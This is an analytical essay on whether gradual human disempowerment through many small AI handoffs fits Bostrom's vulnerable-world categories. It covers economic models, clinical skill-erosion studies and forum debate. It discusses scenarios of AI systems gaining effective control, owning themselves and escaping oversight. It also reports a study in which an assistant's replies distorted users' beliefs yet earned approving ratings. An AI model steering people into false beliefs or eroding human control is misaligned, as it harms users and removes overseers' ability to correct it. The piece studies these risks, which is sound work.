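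Suppose *X* is 4, *E* is 1 and *D* is 0.05. The right-hand side is 1/5 + 0.05, or 0.25, so the next stock is 4 again, and people learn as much as they lose. If AI advice halves their effort, so that *E* is 0.5, the stock falls to 3.67 in one period. It would settle at about 2.9 if effort fell no further. But people benefit less from effort when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so they cut back again.

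If a 1 per cent fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by less than 4 per cent, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If effort falls by more than that, general knowledge can shrink towards nothing, and it always does once the AI is accurate enough. The AI's advice then becomes worthless too, because in the model, knowing the particulars of a case is useless without general knowledge. Long-run welfare can rise and then fall as AI becomes more accurate, so the best AI for society may be less accurate than engineers could make it.

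A response of more than 4 per cent is very strong, and Acemoglu and colleagues point out that institutions can weaken it. Medical schools, for example, require years of training however good the available advice is. Total collapse is therefore mainly a possibility in fields where people can stop learning once it no longer benefits them, but partial loss of knowledge can occur under much weaker conditions.

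The people who use the AI gain, and those who come later lose. A single user's contribution to that loss is less clear. The model simplifies the mathematics by treating people as a continuous mass, in which each person adds an infinitesimal amount to general knowledge. No single person's reliance on AI measurably reduces that knowledge, though everyone's reliance together can destroy it. Because of this simplification, the model appears to show a disaster made of harmless acts, which Kagan thought impossible. In a town of 10,000 people who contribute equally, each supplies a ten-thousandth of the effort, and withdrawing it does a small harm later. A greenhouse gas emission likewise does a small, delayed harm.

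In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model completely replaces the last and consists of identical people. Real generations overlap, and Robbins argues that including this overlap would change the paper's main results about stability. A doctor who trained before AI can presumably teach younger colleagues for decades, which would slow the decline and give people time to notice it, though the teaching would help less if the younger doctors saw no reason to learn.

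Another weakness of the basic model is its assumption that AI adds no general knowledge. That is already too pessimistic for biology, where the AI system AlphaFold has predicted the structures of proteins that nobody had worked out by experiment. When Acemoglu and colleagues allow AI to produce some knowledge without human help, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though AI advice still discourages learning unless AI can replace human effort perfectly. If it could, society would keep its knowledge without needing people to produce it, which would solve the problem Acemoglu and colleagues describe but worsen the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

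Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turn to AI for the same help. There has been a similar decline on Wikipedia in topics that ChatGPT handles well. The studies measure contributions, not understanding, so programmers may still know as much as before, but the model predicts that contributions will fall first.

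A 2025 study of doctors provides more direct evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, but still carried out some colonoscopies without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that in the three months before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent.

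That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not randomly assign examinations to the two periods, and the review notes that the season, the mix of patients or an unrelated trend could explain part of the difference. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that took years to acquire. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, which would presumably be easier to fix.

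If the AI did cause the fall, the patients harmed were those whose doctors examined them without it. Each use of the software may have had no noticeable effect on a doctor's skill. The harm is individual, however, because any decline in a doctor's skill came from that doctor's own habits. The study does not show that one doctor's use of AI made other doctors worse. The group would be harmed if so many doctors lost the skill that a hospital could not find anyone to do the work when the system failed.

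### Do users really gain?

Colonoscopy also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a handoff benefits anyone. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review from July 2026, reports that many randomised trials have found higher detection rates with AI, particularly for very small growths, but that nobody yet knows whether finding these prevents deaths from cancer. Doctors who use AI remove 39 per cent more growths called hyperplastic polyps, which can mean unnecessary procedures, extra cost and anxiety without preventing any cancer. A doctor who uses AI may therefore score better on detection rate, the standard measure, without helping patients any more.

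The measured benefit also varies widely between trials. An Italian trial found that AI raised the detection rate from 40 to 54 per cent. But *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, a randomised trial published in 2024, found no real difference among experienced doctors, whose rate was 43 per cent without AI and 44 per cent with it. They found more of another type of growth with AI.

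Suppose that using AI erodes doctors' skill, so that detection falls by 6 percentage points in the examinations they do without it, as in Poland. If AI raises detection by 14 points in the examinations where they do use it, as in Italy, a clinic finds more adenomas if it uses AI in more than 30 per cent of examinations. If the gain is only 1 point, the clinic has to use AI in about 86 per cent of examinations to break even. The figures come from different countries and patients, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that the same tool could increase the number of adenomas found in one clinic and reduce it in another.

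Users may be poor judges of whether they have gained. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their values. They call this "situational disempowerment". It concerns how well one person thinks and acts in a particular situation, whereas gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of influence over society.

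An AI model classified the conversations for privacy reasons. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development. The typical handoff at work is therefore much safer than these cases.

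Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.048 per cent of conversations suggested that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018 per cent that a user had acted against their values. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The phrase "it wasn't me" appeared in such conversations. These figures probably miss people who never returned to say what happened.

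Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them noticed and regretted it.

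People who leave ratings may not be typical, and a reply that encourages a mistake can still be warm and useful in other ways. But the result is good evidence that users can be satisfied with replies that don't benefit them, especially when the harm is a false belief, since users have no reason to complain until they find out they were misled.

The study provides much less evidence about harm to a group because it looks at one conversation at a time. Sharma and colleagues suggest that wider harm might arise because teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. Their data do not test this hypothesis. The harm they do find falls mainly on the person who asked for help. Such a conversation could count as "slightly damaging" if the term requires an act to harm the person who does it, but it isn't a handoff that benefited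 the person who made it.

Companies face a similar uncertainty. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that share had not risen. This is evidence against the premise that handoffs generally benefit the firms that make them. Some companies may have paid for AI that didn't work well, or used it too little for the effect to show.

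But a firm can have a strong reason to use AI even if its profit hardly changes. In the model with seven firms, each ends up only 1.6 ahead after automating 65 tasks, yet it would lose money if it alone cut back. Competition may also lead firms to pass the benefit on to customers through lower prices, and staff may keep some of it as free time. The survey question is about the change in profit, not what profit would have been if the firm had held back while its rivals used AI, so the answers don't distinguish these cases from failed projects.

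Whether a process counts as Type-2b may depend more on the benefits people expect than on the benefits they get. A Type-2b vulnerability requires many actors to have incentives, and Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition refers to *perceived* self-interest. A manager who wrongly expects AI to raise profits has the same motive to use it as one who is right. The process as a whole could therefore still be Type-2b even if many handoffs don't benefit the people who make them.

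If firms adopt AI because they overestimate it, better information could persuade them to wait, which might stop the process. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, however, every firm already knows exactly what will happen but still automates, because each earns more by doing so. McKinsey's figure is therefore mildly reassuring if it reflects mistakes, but not if it reflects competition. Such mistakes also become rarer as AI improves and delivers more of the benefits firms expect.

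### How large the losses are and whether they last

No measured loss comes close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The three studies found a narrower range of topics among AI papers, a drop of 6 percentage points in unassisted detection at four medical centres, and harm to users in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. None shows that people have lost control of an institution, let alone a civilization. The larger losses come from models and depend on assumptions such as the share of income that workers spend in one industry or how readily people stop learning.

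Many of the losses would also be easy to reverse at first. A firm can go back to human evaluators while there are still evaluators to hire, and a hospital can ask doctors to practise without AI. Automation that requires a large investment is harder to undo. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that firms cannot recover much of what they spend on it, which is one reason they doubt companies could enforce an agreement to hold back.

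General knowledge could be the hardest to restore. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, describes a remedy in two phases. Society would suspend the use of AI agents until general knowledge had recovered past the "tipping point" for collapse, and then permanently limit how accurate the agents' advice could be. In the version of the model where knowledge can collapse, a lower tipping point exists even without AI, and if knowledge fell below it, a suspension would come too late. The remedy also needs a government able and willing to impose it, but gradual disempowerment would weaken people's ability to make a government act.

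## Whether lost human control counts as devastation

Handoffs that cost people control of their government form a Type-2b case only if their combined effect is civilizational devastation. Bostrom defines this as a destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall in world GDP of more than half for over a decade. Some versions of gradual disempowerment would clearly be that bad, but others would leave people richer than they are today. A government that people can no longer pressure into acting might still keep them fed, housed and entertained.

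### Rich without influence, or poor without it

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People keep their wealth, and may become much richer, but have less and less influence over what happens. Wages fall towards zero as a share of GDP, and people live on investments, state payments or a basic income. Eventually almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as enormous computing centres used for goals that no person has. People still vote, and crime may fall, but ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. Kulveit and colleagues compare the effect on culture to the situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but their cultures are marginal within the surrounding states.

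In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food more expensive even as total output rose. Markets might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people use, once people account for very little of the spending. Entertainment could stay cheap. Kulveit and colleagues also use the term for a loss of basic freedom, in which a state that no longer needs its citizens treats them as a threat or a nuisance and governs them by laws they can't understand.

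World output could look the same in both outcomes. Suppose the world now produces 100 a year and people consume 70 of it. All figures here are invented and ignore inflation.

| | World output | People's consumption | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Relative disempowerment | 400 | 140 | 35% |
| Absolute disempowerment | 400 | 28 | 7% |

People consume twice as much as today under relative disempowerment, and 60 per cent less under absolute disempowerment.

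A collapse in consumption on that scale would almost certainly count as devastation. If food ran short, more than 15 per cent of people could die. Even if they survived, living on 60 per cent less for over a decade would hurt them at least as much as a halving of GDP would. World GDP doesn't have to fall, because Bostrom's definition requires only something "at least as bad". He presumably chose GDP as a measure because production and living standards have usually risen and fallen together. The scenario in which people are well fed but unfree is harder to classify, because there is no agreed way to compare lost freedom with deaths.

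Relative disempowerment fails the test on both measures. Nobody starves, output grows, and people are materially better off. It would fail even if people had lost control for good, because neither measure depends on who makes the decisions. Its slowness doesn't rule it out, since extreme global warming would also unfold over decades. But the process may not destroy anything. Bostrom distinguishes between destroying a civilization and transforming it, and a world of rich people without influence looks more like a transformation.

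Someone who cares enough about self-government could still argue that losing it forever is at least as bad as 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom's wording allows this, but many people would disagree, and no fact about AI would settle the disagreement. The argument is also awkward because Bostrom chose the threshold with remedies such as mass surveillance in mind, and many objections to those remedies are about losing control over one's own life. People who expect to be comfortable with or without influence might well refuse constant surveillance to keep it.

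### What growth and pay measure

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income from the country's production. Neither figure measures control, so fast growth combined with a falling share for workers would not by itself show that relative disempowerment had begun.

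Growth statistics count production regardless of who directs it, so a data centre adds as much as a hospital that costs the same to build. Growth is also too volatile to be a good measure of control. US growth was only 0.2 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 and changed sharply over the following nine months, but Americans' control over their economy surely did not change as much.

The pay figure is more relevant. Employers pay for work they need, so a long decline would suggest that they need people less. But much of the income that doesn't go to employees goes to other people, including shareholders, landlords and the self-employed. Because the figure leaves out the self-employed, it may not be comparable with the roughly 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues give for labour's share over the past century. Pay can also stay the same while control disappears, for example if a purchasing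 manager earns her old salary for approving whatever orders an AI system chooses.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, how much those systems spend without supervision, and how much democratic procedures still affect what governments do. These measures would come closer to showing who is in control, but someone would first have to decide when a manager's approval is more than a formality.

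### A loss with no way back

Bostrom also mentions an existential-risk version of his hypothesis, which replaces devastation with existential catastrophe, meaning either the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or "the permanent blighting of our future potential for realizing value". The second doesn't require anyone to die. For example, Bostrom says that a complete end to technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about relative disempowerment. Even if living standards never fell below today's, they argue, people would lose enormous potential because they could no longer direct resources towards ends they chose.

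The two versions therefore classify some outcomes differently:

| Outcome | Devastation, judged by deaths and GDP | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Famine kills a fifth of humanity, and the survivors regain control | Yes | No |
| People stay rich, lose control for 30 years, then regain it | No | No |
| People stay rich but lose control forever, and the future is far worse than it could have been | No | Yes |
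| People lose control and die out, and nothing of value replaces them | Yes | Yes |

The existential version covers the case where people are rich but lose control forever. The standard version excludes it if deaths and GDP are the only measures of badness, though Bostrom may not have intended that. He describes the standard threshold as lower than existential catastrophe, which suggests that he would also count anything that permanently ruins the future as devastation. That reading works if "at least as bad" covers the loss of everything later generations might have achieved. A reader who counts only what happens to people over the next few decades would still see no devastation. Counting relative disempowerment as a Type-2b catastrophe therefore requires adopting the existential version, giving great weight to the distant future, or valuing self-government very highly for its own sake.

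The existential version also requires the loss to be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) require that people lose meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and limited interruptions of control are not enough. People can keep meaningful influence without supervising every decision, provided they can challenge decisions, change the objectives and revise the arrangements under which AI operates.

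Two ministries could therefore look alike today and have very different prospects. Suppose both let AI decide every benefit claim, and neither has officials left who could do the work. In one country, parliament can still cancel the contract, universities still teach the subject, and new caseworkers could be trained in three years. In the other, nobody is left to train them, the law has become too complicated for people to read, and automated police stop protests before they start, so only this country might have lost control permanently.

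Even there, a failure to recover by a particular date wouldn't prove permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki say that a claim of permanence needs an account of why realistic ways of regaining control would remain unavailable. Kulveit and colleagues provide part of that account by explaining how strikes, votes and protests could lose their force. This makes a long period of powerlessness plausible, but it is much harder to show that no later generation could end it, particularly if some AI systems were willing to help.

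Sienicki and Sienicki also use a short formula to explain why people who look only for disasters would miss this outcome. Let *p* be the chance of a civilization-scale AI catastrophe, and *Q* the chance of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment if one happens. Let *r* be the chance of reaching one of these outcomes without such a catastrophe. The total chance of an existential outcome is then:

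*p*(1 − *Q*) + *r*

They don't estimate any of these numbers. If *p* were 10 per cent, *Q* 80 per cent and *r* 3 per cent, the total would be 2 + 3, or 5 per cent, and someone who studied only catastrophes would count only the 2 per cent. A peaceful and prosperous slide into permanent disempowerment counts entirely towards *r*.

### What a single handoff damages

If people can lose control without becoming poorer, we should be able to say what a single handoff damages when it lowers nobody's welfare. One proposal is that it slightly reduces people's shared capacity to correct their institutions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) helps make this precise by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes setting new goals when circumstances change. Control also requires a working loop of sensing what is happening,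 deciding what to do and intervening. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

A caseworker in a benefits office is part of such a loop, because she sees what a rule does to claimants and can try to get it changed. Suppose an office has 100 caseworkers, and the government issues a rule that would ruin some claimants. Each caseworker has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing the problem and getting the rule withdrawn. With *n* caseworkers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

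| Caseworkers | Chance that one of them stops the rule | Percentage points lost if one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.03 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0 |

Each time software replaces a caseworker, claimants lose some protection, even if the software handles ordinary claims better and the caseworker finds an equally good job. The loss is very small at first but much larger with later replacements, as in case B. In reality, caseworkers talk to one another, so their chances of reporting a bad rule aren't independent. The software might also report bad rules, perhaps more reliably than people do, which would protect claimants for as long as whoever controlled the software wanted such reports.

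If a loss of capacity counts as damage, each of these handoffs is fairly literally "slightly damaging". A critic could reply that losing a capacity harms people only if they would have needed it. If the government never issues a ruinous rule, replacing the caseworkers who would have objected to one doesn't harm claimants.

A locked fire exit also hurts nobody on a day without a fire, but people still consider it dangerous because they don't know when a fire will start. Replacing caseworkers is dangerous for the same reason. If there are 20 of them and a 2 per cent chance of a ruinous rule each year, one more replacement adds about 0.04 percentage points to the yearly chance that such a rule goes unstopped. This answers the critic only if people might need the protection. A government that expects no objections also has less reason to avoid ruinous rules. So if Kulveit and colleagues are right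 that institutions serve people partly because they depend on those people, losing the capacity to object makes it more likely that people will need it, whereas locking an exit doesn't make fires more likely.

Control may also be valuable in itself. A woman who never votes still loses something if the state removes her from the electoral register. If so, a handoff would do slight damage even if nobody ever needed the lost control. This is much weaker support for the claim that these losses add up to devastation, since most people would presumably rather lose a vote they never use than see millions die.

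### Aristocrats and retirees

On the forum page where Kulveit and colleagues shared their paper, Matthew Barnett objected that a peaceful loss of relative power might be a good thing. He compared it to the aristocracy's loss of influence because of the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett argued that people and AI systems could similarly both gain from trade, and that AI systems may have interests that matter morally. A flourishing AI civilization could then be worth having, even if people held less power in it.

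Ian Turner asked what people could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett replied that they could own land, businesses and investments, and live off them as retirees do, with the law protecting their property. Every individual today is far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't live in fear of it. Turner doubted that laws could bind AI systems much more capable than people, and asked whether chimpanzees could have used the law to keep humans out of their habitat. He also suggested that AI systems would earn higher returns than people and eventually own everything.

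If AI systems only earned higher returns than people, people would be disempowered only relative to the AI systems. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all capital and reinvest a return of 3 per cent a year, while AI systems own 1 per cent and reinvest a return of 6 per cent. The AI systems would catch up after about 160 years, but by then people's wealth would have grown more than a hundredfold. People would be in serious trouble only if the prices of land and food rose faster than their wealth, or if the law stopped protecting their property.

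The decline of the aristocracy gives some reason to worry that the law would not protect people who had lost power. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2025 essay by Millidge, who uses this decline to argue that owning capital isn't enough to keep power during rapid technological growth. English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This wasn't disastrous for them, because they remained citizens of a state that needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, and so had reasons to treat people tolerably well. If AI removed those reasons, people would be relying on laws they could no longer enforce.

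Barnett is right that losing relative power isn't bad in itself. Chin and colleagues cite a related point by Nyholm, that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not. If AI systems have interests of their own and use the future well, the loss of human control might not damage the future's potential, and the existential version would not apply. This is very uncertain, though, and relying on it would be risky if people could not reverse the result.

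### Some people might stay in charge

Another objection is that power would pass to a small number of people instead of leaving humanity altogether. Companies run by AI would still have shareholders, who would collect the profits and want to keep them. These shareholders could ask AI systems to warn them about anything that threatened their position. Self-interest might be enough to keep some people in control, even without an agreement among them.

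Competition alone doesn't defeat this argument. A clothing company whose owner approves every order may lose to a rival whose owner lets AI make all the decisions, but the rival's owner can still spend the profits. Owners would lose power only if they lost their claim on those profits or could no longer tell whether the AI was serving them. Kulveit and colleagues think something like this could happen, because AI might work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, and some AI systems might effectively own themselves. They accept that power could become concentrated among a few people, but think it could also pass to AI. Their case for this is weaker than their case that most people would lose influence, because they also have to explain why the richest and best-advised people would fail to protect themselves.

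For most people, losing control to AI may differ little from losing it to the few people who own the AI. Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it while another has lost it. If ten thousand owners direct the world's AI, the other eight billion people have no more say than they would if nobody directed it. They might live comfortably on what the owners share, or they might starve, which would be devastation whether people or machines caused it. The difference matters more for whether the loss is permanent, because owners who still controlled their AI, or their heirs, could decide to give power back.

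## Whether delegation belongs under another of Bostrom's types

Type-2b requires a great many small actors, so it would be the wrong category if only a few people made the handoffs that mattered most. That may be the case if a few owners end up directing the world's AI. Type-2b would also be wrong if people lost control because nobody foresaw what the handoffs would do, which seems more like an accident. Bostrom offers a test for telling accidents from failures to cooperate, but he doesn't apply it to AI handoffs.

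### Would coordinated actors go ahead?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could set off a reaction that burned up the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead shown a 1 per cent chance, and that settling the matter would have taken ten more years. The leaders of the American bomb project would presumably have wanted everybody to wait, but feared that Germany wouldn't. Bostrom says the case would fit Type-2a even though they would have destroyed the world by accident, because rivalry gave them a reason to take a risk they would rather have avoided.

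A Type-0 vulnerability therefore requires key actors who would go ahead even if they were "adequately coordinated", because they mistakenly believe that the benefits outweigh the costs. If coordination would have stopped them, the case belongs to Type-2, even if they meant no harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) labels gradual loss of control "unintentional" and "multi-agent", but neither label determines the type. Harm can be unintentional in both types, and many agents can share a mistake.

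Which of Bostrom's types delegation belongs under depends on what the people handing over tasks know and how many of them affect the outcome. In each of the three versions below, firms and governments hand tasks to AI for thirty years, and people lose so much control that the result counts as devastation.

### Known costs and hidden costs

In the first version, everyone knows the total cost but can't agree to stop. The thousand firms in case A could be in this position. Each handoff gains the firm that makes it 10 and costs the group 15, so a single body deciding for all of them would allow none and save them 5,000. In case B, where the damage grows, that body would allow about 333 handoffs. The test therefore needs a small adjustment, because coordinated actors would often stop partway instead of refusing at the start. Coordination would prevent the loss in both cases, and the actors are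 many and small, so this version belongs to Type-2b. The fit is still imperfect, because the early handoffs in case B do more good than harm when firms make them.

It also matters who coordinates. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of seven firms, owners who decided together would automate less, but their original workers would still lose about a quarter of their income. The owners would have left other people to bear much of the cost, even though they had cooperated with one another and had not miscalculated.

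The test seems to leave out the workers and citizens who lose their leverage, but one of Bostrom's notes suggests a way to include them. He says that even risky physics experiments may involve a coordination problem, because the officials who fund science may care more about satisfying curiosity, and less about safety, than the public that pays for it. If such a gap between decision-makers and the public counts as a coordination problem, adequate coordination over AI would have to include these workers and citizens.

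In the second version, nobody foresees the full cost. Suppose the firms in case A think that each handoff costs the group 5, when it really costs 15. A body deciding for all of them would approve every handoff, expecting a gain of 5,000, but the firms would lose 5,000. On Bostrom's test, this version is Type-0.

If the stakes are high enough, even a slight suspicion of harm can mean that a case is not Type-0. In the earlier calculation based on Bostrom's income-saving action, each act gains 10 and costs 1,010. If people weren't sure that the harm was real, a coordinated group that cared only about expected income would still refuse once it put the chance of harm above 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1 per cent.

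A larger benefit raises that figure. If each act raised the actor's income by 50 per cent instead of 1 per cent, it would have to cost 1,500 to halve total income, and the group would go ahead unless it put the chance of harm above 500 ÷ 1,500, or 33 per cent. So the more people expect to gain from AI, the more willing they would be to take the risk even if they were coordinated, and the closer delegation comes to Type-0. Researchers have published warnings for years, so the danger isn't hidden from everybody, but firms and governments may still think it very unlikely.

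Delegation fits Type-0 poorly, mainly because of timing. Bostrom defines the type by what happens by default when somebody discovers a technology, and his strangelet experiment destroys the planet before anyone can learn from it. Handoffs take decades. If people recognise the danger in year 15, they will still have incentives to hand over tasks, and from then on they are in the first version. People burned coal for generations before scientists understood what it did to the climate, and they still burn it. Chlorofluorocarbons also began as a hidden danger, but governments agreed to phase them out, which Bostrom cites as a success. Unless the danger stays hidden until the end, a slow Type-0 case therefore tends to become a coordination problem, which people may or may not solve.

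The harm from delegation might stay hidden for a long time. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that administrations using AI may deal with failures internally, so the public never hears about them and cannot contest them. Niu finds that higher state capacity and more digital administration are associated with fewer publicly visible AI failures, after controlling for the growth of the AI sector. This could be because capable governments hide their failures better or because they have fewer of them.

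### Rulers who no longer need their people

In the third version, a few governments make the decisive handoffs. Suppose half a dozen of them, together ruling about half the world's people, let AI run their police, armies and tax offices. In a note, Bostrom describes something close to this, with leaders who would kill an extremely large fraction of their own populations to keep power or gain resources. Today that would usually backfire, because it would spark revolts and crash the economy. But if a centralised AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could easily replace workers, these risks would deter leaders less. Several such regimes could then reach the threshold of devastation together, which Bostrom calls a special case of Type-2a.

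In the note, Bostrom anticipates part of what Kulveit and colleagues argued more than five years later, that rulers treat people tolerably partly because they need them. But he adds that in many of these scenarios, rulers would also have less reason to kill. The AI police would keep them in power anyway, and automation would make it cheap to keep everyone comfortable. Suppose a country's income rises from 100 to 1,000, and giving its citizens today's standard of living costs 70. That cost falls from 70 per cent of income to 7 per cent. A secure ruler might gladly pay it, but one who feared a rival that was spending the same 7 per cent on weapons might not.

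Oil states give some idea of what to expect. In Saudi Arabia and Oman, oil money has given most citizens a fairly comfortable life but little say in government. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly groups them with Venezuela as states that live off oil and where most citizens live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are better evidence for Bostrom's hopeful remark, and for an outcome in which people are well off but powerless.

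Bostrom's note fits the end of this version, when a ruler decides to carry out a massacre, better than it fits the earlier handoffs. Those handoffs make the massacre possible by removing restraints on the ruler, but each may have looked like good administration. On this reading, gradual disempowerment would be a way to create a Type-2a vulnerability, and the handoffs could still have the structure of Type-2b if there were enough of them.

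A few firms could also be decisive. Bostrom says a race to develop machine superintelligence could be a Type-2a vulnerability, because a leading developer might launch an unsafe system to avoid losing its lead. But a company that sells AI bookkeepers doesn't replace anybody until customers buy them. If other suppliers would step in, the customers' combined purchases matter more than any one seller's decision, just as drivers collectively matter more than any one oil company. If three companies could end the trade by no longer selling, Type-2a would fit better, because those companies would be the powerful actors.

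### Handoffs that make later handoffs harder to stop

Another possible misfit concerns governance. Bostrom's types treat weak governance as a background condition, in which actors do damage because nobody can reliably stop them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that handoffs also weaken people's ability to stop further handoffs.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check. First, one system's influence over another can work against people as easily as for them. Money can fund campaigns for weaker rules as well as stronger ones, and AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation. Second, using one system to correct another can shift the burden onto the system that was still working. Third, all three systems face similar incentives, so a state that tries to protect workers from automation is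 also under pressure to automate itself.

Suppose a government collects 100 a year, 80 from taxing people and 20 from taxing companies. If everyone refused to work or pay, it would lose 80. AI then takes over most jobs, and the government collects 80 from AI companies and only 20 from people, to whom it pays a basic income of 60. A strike would now cost the government at most 20, and it could respond by withholding the basic income. Redistribution may leave people no poorer than before, but they have lost most of their leverage over the state, and the state has gained leverage over them.

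Other remedies have similar weaknesses. If the state polices AI-made culture to protect its citizens, it gains power over what they believe. If citizens get more power over the state, the state becomes more vulnerable to whatever shapes their opinions, which may be AI. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* argues that governments should tax AI before they lose all incentive to do so. Taxing AI early would help secure people's incomes, but it would not secure their leverage.

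Case B shows why this loss of control makes timing important. Suppose the thousand firms can impose a cap until they have made 500 handoffs, after which people have too little leverage to enforce one.

| Handoffs made | Firms' total gain or loss | Can they still impose a cap? |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | +1,667 | Yes |
| 500 | +1,250 | Last chance |
| 667 | −3 | No |
| 1,000 | −5,000 | No |

At the last chance to impose a cap, the firms are still 1,250 better off than if none had made a handoff. If they wait until the total is a loss, they will be 167 handoffs too late. They would instead have to watch the effect of each new handoff, which turns negative at the 334th. Bostrom warned that the time between recognising a vulnerability and having to deal with it could be short or even negative, for example because people deny the danger, and in this example the handoffs themselves use up that time.

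*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) models a similar process called a "capacity cascade". Institutions keep moving their analysts from long-term work to whatever crisis is attracting attention. They then rely more on AI because they have lost the expertise to do without it, and find it increasingly hard to justify rebuilding that expertise. In the simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. Since the model describes institutions that don't exist yet, these figures are meant to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast when it will happen.

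Some handoffs weaken control over AI much more than others. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For* (2026) compares reliance on AI to representative democracy. Citizens can let representatives make the laws and still govern themselves, as long as journalists, courts, opposition parties and others can criticise the representatives and help to replace them. By that standard, a clothing company that automates its purchasing weakens control over AI only a little, while an audit office that automates its investigations may weaken it a lot.

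### More policing, less control

A defender of Bostrom's typology could reply that it already allows for all this. Bostrom notes that anarchy is a matter of degree, and under his hypothesis civilization need only "sufficiently" leave the semi-anarchic default condition. If handoffs weaken regulators and parliaments, the world moves deeper into that condition, and an existing Type-2b problem becomes harder to fix. His example of a runaway mob is similar, since each recruit presumably makes the mob harder for the police to stop. Type-2b therefore seems to include at least one process that weakens the means of stopping it.

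This reply is less convincing when handoffs make states stronger. AI police and surveillance would make it much easier to stop individuals from breaking the law, so in this respect the world would move away from the semi-anarchic condition. But citizens would become less able to restrain their governments, a change that the condition doesn't measure.

Governments could lose control too. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes how algorithms can improve public services and extend a state's reach, but also how states may lack the technical means to use their formal authority. The problem is often worse for poorer countries that depend on digital infrastructure controlled from elsewhere. A government could therefore know where every citizen is and still be unable to change the software that decides their benefits.

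Bostrom's general remedies are extremely effective policing and strong global governance, which he thinks would together be enough to stabilise most vulnerabilities. He admits in a note that either might make things worse, for example if leaders with powerful surveillance were more prone to foolish decisions. Enforcing a limit on handoffs adds a further difficulty, because an inspectorate large enough to check how every firm uses AI would probably need AI to do it, which would itself be a large handoff. By contrast, a government can enforce a limit on emissions without emitting much itself.

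### Does AI make agreement easier?

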